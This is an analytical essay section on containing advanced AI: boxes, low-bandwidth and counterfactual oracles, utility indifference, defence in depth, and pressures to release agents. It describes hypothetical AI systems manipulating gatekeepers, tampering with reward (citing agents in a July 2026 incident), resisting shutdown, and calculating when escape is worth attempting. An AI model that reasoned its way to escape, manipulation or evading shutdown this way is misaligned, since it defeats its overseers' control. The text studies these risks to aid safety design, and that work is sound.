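The low-bandwidth oracle largely avoids the problem of defining an event. Its designers list the permitted answers, so they don't need a general definition of reading or deception. They still have to correctly predict what people will do after each answer.

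### Events that the system can influence

A boxed system can influence whether the gatekeeper opens the box, because it can talk to the gatekeeper. The designs that avoid this problem rely on events that nobody controls, such as the random draw that erases an oracle's answer or the quantum measurement in Armstrong's detonator.

This creates a conflict, because people usually want their own decisions to control the system. If they decide when to shut an agent down, the agent may gain by influencing them. If a random event decides, neither the agent nor the people can influence it. Armstrong's compromise is to have the button pressed automatically in rare cases, which leaves people in charge of nearly every case, but the agent prepares for the wrong ones.

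BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, has a similar difficulty. It stops earning reward for an episode once its operator opens the door. If the operator described worrying symptoms and asked whether to see a doctor immediately, the agent would have a reason to say no. The room removes the agent's interest in everything outside, but the operator decides to leave while still inside, and the agent has an incentive to prevent that decision.

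### Tampering with reward

A box affects what the system inside it would gain by tampering, though it does not determine how the system earns reward. If the scoring takes place on an outside computer, the system has a reason to reach that computer, as the agents in the July 2026 incident apparently did. If the scoring takes place inside the box, the system may be able to give itself perfect scores without leaving. That would make it useless, but less dangerous than a system with a reason to get out.

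The counterfactual oracle has the same weakness if it can corrupt its judge.

An agent whose utility function concerns real outcomes has less reason to alter a score, since falsely recording a chess win doesn't win the game. But indifference adds two other things the agent could tamper with, the corrective reward and the estimates that determine its size.

### Successors, copies and rivals

A box confines only one system, so if that system designs another, somebody can build and use the new one outside while the original stays in its box. Utility indifference fails more directly, since an indifferent agent would leave the stopping code out of its construction cranes to save even a trivial amount of resources. A counterfactual oracle's forecast can become self-fulfilling if people consult another oracle after the first one's answer is erased.

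A box does have an advantage here, because a confined system can't build a successor unless somebody carries out its instructions. People can therefore inspect the design first, but this helps only if they can recognise a dangerous one, and an AI might design something they can't understand.

Rival systems may also make an escape attempt more attractive. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that an AI might act against people even with a poor chance of success if it expected another AI to act first. In the earlier example, where honesty was worth 0.9, a successful escape 1 and a failed attempt 0, the oracle tried to escape only if its chance of success was above 90%. If the oracle also thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will soon take over and leave it with nothing unless it has already escaped, honesty is worth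 0.45, and the oracle tries if its chance of success is above 45%.

The threat of being shut down for a failed attempt deters a system less when it expects to gain little by continuing to run. A perfect box would still contain such a system, and a rival that might arise later would not matter to an agent with no goal beyond its current episode.

### People who misuse the results

None of these methods ensures that people use the results well. A criminal who asks a perfectly confined and honest oracle how to make a poison may get a correct answer and kill people with it, even though the oracle has manipulated nobody. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button will carry out a criminal's instructions until somebody presses the button, and the criminal may be the only person who can.

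The low-bandwidth oracle gives some protection if a responsible person writes the list, because a recipe for poison wouldn't be on it. Changing a system's motives instead of restricting its abilities may not give this protection, because a system with no wish to harm anyone can still give information to someone who does.

### Restraint and absence of motive

Soares and colleagues argue against relying on restraint at all. If a toaster design burns bread, they write, engineers should redesign the toaster so that it doesn't get too hot, rather than add a refrigerating element that competes with the heating coil. Likewise, they think it is unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Such a system would search for ways to defeat its makers, and Soares and colleagues consider any code that runs this search dangerous, even if the makers expect it to fail.

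They are confident enough of this to suggest abandoning any project that can't produce a corrigible system. The low-bandwidth oracle fails their test, because it might choose an answer that led to its escape if the list included one. The counterfactual oracle comes much closer to passing. As long as the judge is secure, it gains nothing by escaping, so it has no reason to look for a way out.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom held in 2012 that every oracle should have physical precautions, although these would not make it safe on their own. Armstrong is an author of both papers, and the two positions are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the toaster argument is about what designers should aim for. It doesn't show that they should drop physical precautions once they have fixed the design of the system itself.

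The main disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows whether a system has a dangerous motive. If developers wrongly believe they have removed it, a box protects people from the mistake, and a failed escape attempt would alert the developers to it. An unconfined system might give no warning before it did serious harm. However, developers who trust a box may run a system they would otherwise have abandoned. That is a good reason to forbid projects that depend on restraining a system known to be hostile, but not to remove the box from a system that seems friendly.

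Some recent work tries to give a system a motive that would make its escape less dangerous. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. If such a system gained control of its own computer, it might switch itself off. But to get any work from it, people would have to prevent it from doing so until the work was finished, so they would again be restraining a system that wanted something else. If it couldn't reach the switch, it might also do harm to make people press it. Soares and colleagues showed that this can happen when a system assigns too much utility to shutdown.

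### Layers that fail together

The usual way to combine these methods is defence in depth, which means using several precautions so that one can work when another fails. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, applies it to AI boxing, using principles from nuclear safety engineering. A treacherous turn is when an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. Turchin considers boxing weak on its own, but thinks it could stop some AIs that attempt a treacherous turn if added to other measures.

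Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the protection gained from layering techniques depends heavily on whether they fail for different reasons. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. But if all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the chance is 10%, ten times higher than with a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

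Most real cases would fall between these extremes. Suppose a box and a motivational control each have a 10% chance of failing, and half of those failures happen to both at once because the system is much more capable than anyone realised. If their other failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 5.3%, with 5% from the shared cause and about 0.3% from independent failures that coincide. If all their failures were independent, it would be 1%. Adding more layers with the same weakness could not bring the chance that every layer fails below 5%.

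Dung and Mai compare seven methods of making AI safe against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as sudden jumps in capability, collusion between AIs and deception that emerges early in training. They find that the cheapest methods, mostly variations on current training, share almost all their weaknesses with one another. Six of the seven methods could fail if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, the predictor without goals, but they expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They call their analysis exploratory, and it relies more on judgement than on experiments.

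They don't assess boxes or utility indifference, and they leave out monitoring and similar controls, which they consider promising extra layers because these work so differently from training. The same reasoning favours a box, since a flaw in the model's training doesn't weaken an air gap and a broken lock leaves the model's goals unchanged. But a box and a trained model can fail together if both depend on the same people. An operator who trusts the model too much may misjudge its motives and also let it out of the box.

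Methods combine best when they need different things to go right. For example, operators could make a counterfactual oracle choose its answers from a short list. If the random draw turned out to be predictable, the list would still limit what the oracle could do. If one answer on the list were unexpectedly dangerous, the oracle would have no reason to choose it for that effect as long as the draw and the judge worked. However, the oracle could no longer describe an idea nobody had thought of.

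One precaution can also weaken another, as when indifference stopped the explosives from deterring Armstrong's AI. Dung and Mai warn that developers may be unable to use two methods on the same system. They recommend keeping some methods in reserve, such as Thornley's proposal to train agents to have incomplete preferences, in case resistance to shutdown becomes a major problem.

### Whether a precaution makes the eventual failure worse

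The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025) that some precautions do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

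1. A serious safety failure will eventually happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles each year as AI improves. Without a box, a system fails in year two and does 4 units of harm. If a box delays the failure until year five, the system does 32.

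The conclusion that the box is eight times worse depends on the first premise. If people have a 90% chance of finding a permanent solution while the box holds, and the box otherwise fails in year five, the expected harm is 0.1 × 32 = 3.2, which is less than 4. In this example, the box is worthwhile if its chance of failure is below 12.5%.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that near-perfect safety is very hard to achieve. Precautions depend on fallible people and machines, and safety requires a precision that destruction does not. Even if people's ability to prevent harm generally kept pace with AI's ability to cause it, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect some failure if people keep running ever more powerful systems indefinitely, but weaker reasons to expect one while developers test a particular system for six months.

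A box can also limit the damage from a failure. If the system in the example were certain to fail in year five but the box reduced the harm by nine-tenths, the result would again be 3.2. Cappelen and colleagues class containment and safe interruptibility as mainly this kind of measure. They also allow for measures that both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock may let the climber go higher, but she can also grab them on the way down, so providing them could be a great idea. A box without network access or equipment is more like the handles than the chalk, because it can still reduce the harm once something has gone wrong.

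However, they warn that measures to limit damage may also make the date of a failure less certain. If harm doubles each year, a failure certain to come in year five does 32 units of harm. A failure equally likely in year three or year seven does an average of (8 + 128)/2 = 68 units, although the average date is the same. This matters if a box stops most early failures but occasionally lets one through much later. But the example gives no reason to think that boxes generally do this, and a box that becomes stricter as the system improves might have the opposite effect.

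The argument also involves ranking precautions by how bad the first failure would be. Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which this ranking goes wrong. A terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the attack on the village can be prevented. Preventing it makes the first attack fifteen times larger but still saves 2,000 lives. They accept that cases like this require assessing everything that follows, though they doubt that AI presents such a simple choice. For example, a system that appears safe may attract more investment, which could bring a larger disaster sooner.

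Small failures may also teach people something. Sterri and Skjelbred contrast preventing accidents with leveraging them, and compare the choice to the political dispute over whether socialists should oppose reforms that make workers' lives better, for fear that workers will lose interest in replacing capitalism. A similar worry about AI is that preventing every minor accident will leave people complacent about a major one.

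Developers can learn from attempts that a box stops, so they don't have to let accidents happen. Investigators can publish what went wrong. Cappelen and colleagues count an event as a failure only if it is directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so people could learn from many smaller incidents before the first failure.

The argument works best against measures that mainly make developers willing to build or release something more powerful. Utility indifference could be one of these, if developers gave an indifferent agent more freedom and the adjustment then failed. The argument fits a strict box less well, because a strict box usually slows a system down. As a commenter under the paper's abstract noted, the argument doesn't apply to a pause in development, because a pause stops developers from building more powerful systems.

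### Competition and the pressure to release

Even a perfect box protects people only from the system inside it. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that confinement assumes developers want to confine their AI. One careful group may confine its system, but another may then build a similar one and deliberately release it.

Suppose ten organisations each have a 5% chance per year of releasing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If one organisation builds a perfect box and never opens it, the chance falls only to 37%. This is a reason to want rules that apply to every organisation, and to use whatever time a box provides, since the others may not wait.

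Sotala also describes why the owners of a confined system might release it themselves:

- **Profit or competition.** A company may do better if an AI can act without waiting for approval, particularly if its competitors already allow this.
- **Ethics.** Its makers may come to see the AI as something like their child, or think that confining it is wrong.
- **Confidence.** They may believe, correctly or not, that the AI is too weak to be dangerous or that it shares human values.
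- **Desperation.** Someone who is dying or losing a war may prefer a small chance that the AI saves them to near-certain death or defeat.

His later summary adds criminal and terrorist motives. A successful box may make people more confident about releasing the system, because every month without an incident makes it look safer, but a system that was waiting to be let out would produce the same record.

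Profit probably creates the most constant pressure. The risk of heavy losses from an autonomous system's mistakes might make companies cautious, but Sotala notes that firms still trusted automated systems with enormous sums after a software fault cost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. He expects start-ups to take more of these risks to overtake established companies, which have more to lose.

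Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that companies now routinely give AI systems the kind of access that a box withholds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. According to the index's website, developers released 24 of them or gave them major new abilities as agents in 2024 and 2025. Browser agents operated at the top two of five levels of autonomy, with few opportunities for people to intervene during a task. Business agents had less autonomy during setup but reached levels three to five once in use.

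Public information about their safety was much more limited. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, but the developers of only four of them had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may have tested the other nine without publishing the results, but outsiders couldn't check. The index covers information available up to the end of 2025. It deliberately selected widely used agents, so it doesn't show what share of all AI systems work this way.

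The index shows that developers have found it worthwhile to connect AI to other software and let it act, which makes it harder to assume that they will confine a more capable system. An agent that books travel, for example, has to reach the outside world to do its job. In a strict box it could only give travel advice, while competitors would still sell agents that make bookings. The index does not, however, show that anyone has released a superintelligent system.

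Dung and Mai use "safety tax" to mean what developers give up to make a system safe, including any loss of performance. As an extreme example, they consider building only AI that is no more capable than the systems of 2010. Those systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but too many people would gain by building something better. Strict boxes and low-bandwidth oracles have a similar problem. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could more easily accept safer but less capable designs, and that political action could make other developers more willing to accept the safety tax. Public funding would help only if the project's sponsors were not in a race, as governments competing for military advantage might be.

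An AI can also gain power without leaving its box. Sotala describes a company whose AI officially gives only advice. After the advice has proved right many times, employees stop checking it. Nobody wants to risk their job by rejecting it, and following it protects them from blame if something goes wrong. The AI still can't act directly, but in practice it makes the company's decisions.

Oracles are especially exposed to this, because people build them to be consulted and trust them more as they prove accurate. Limiting each answer to a few words doesn't prevent it if people follow every answer. Users would have to keep enough expertise and authority to reject the oracle's advice, which becomes harder to justify when that advice is usually better than their own judgment.

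Utility indifference should limit an AI's usefulness in ordinary use less than boxing or oracle designs do, because the agent works almost as it would have without the adjustment until the chosen event occurs. In theory, a company facing competition would therefore be most willing to adopt this method. But companies can't apply it directly to the trained neural networks they now deploy.
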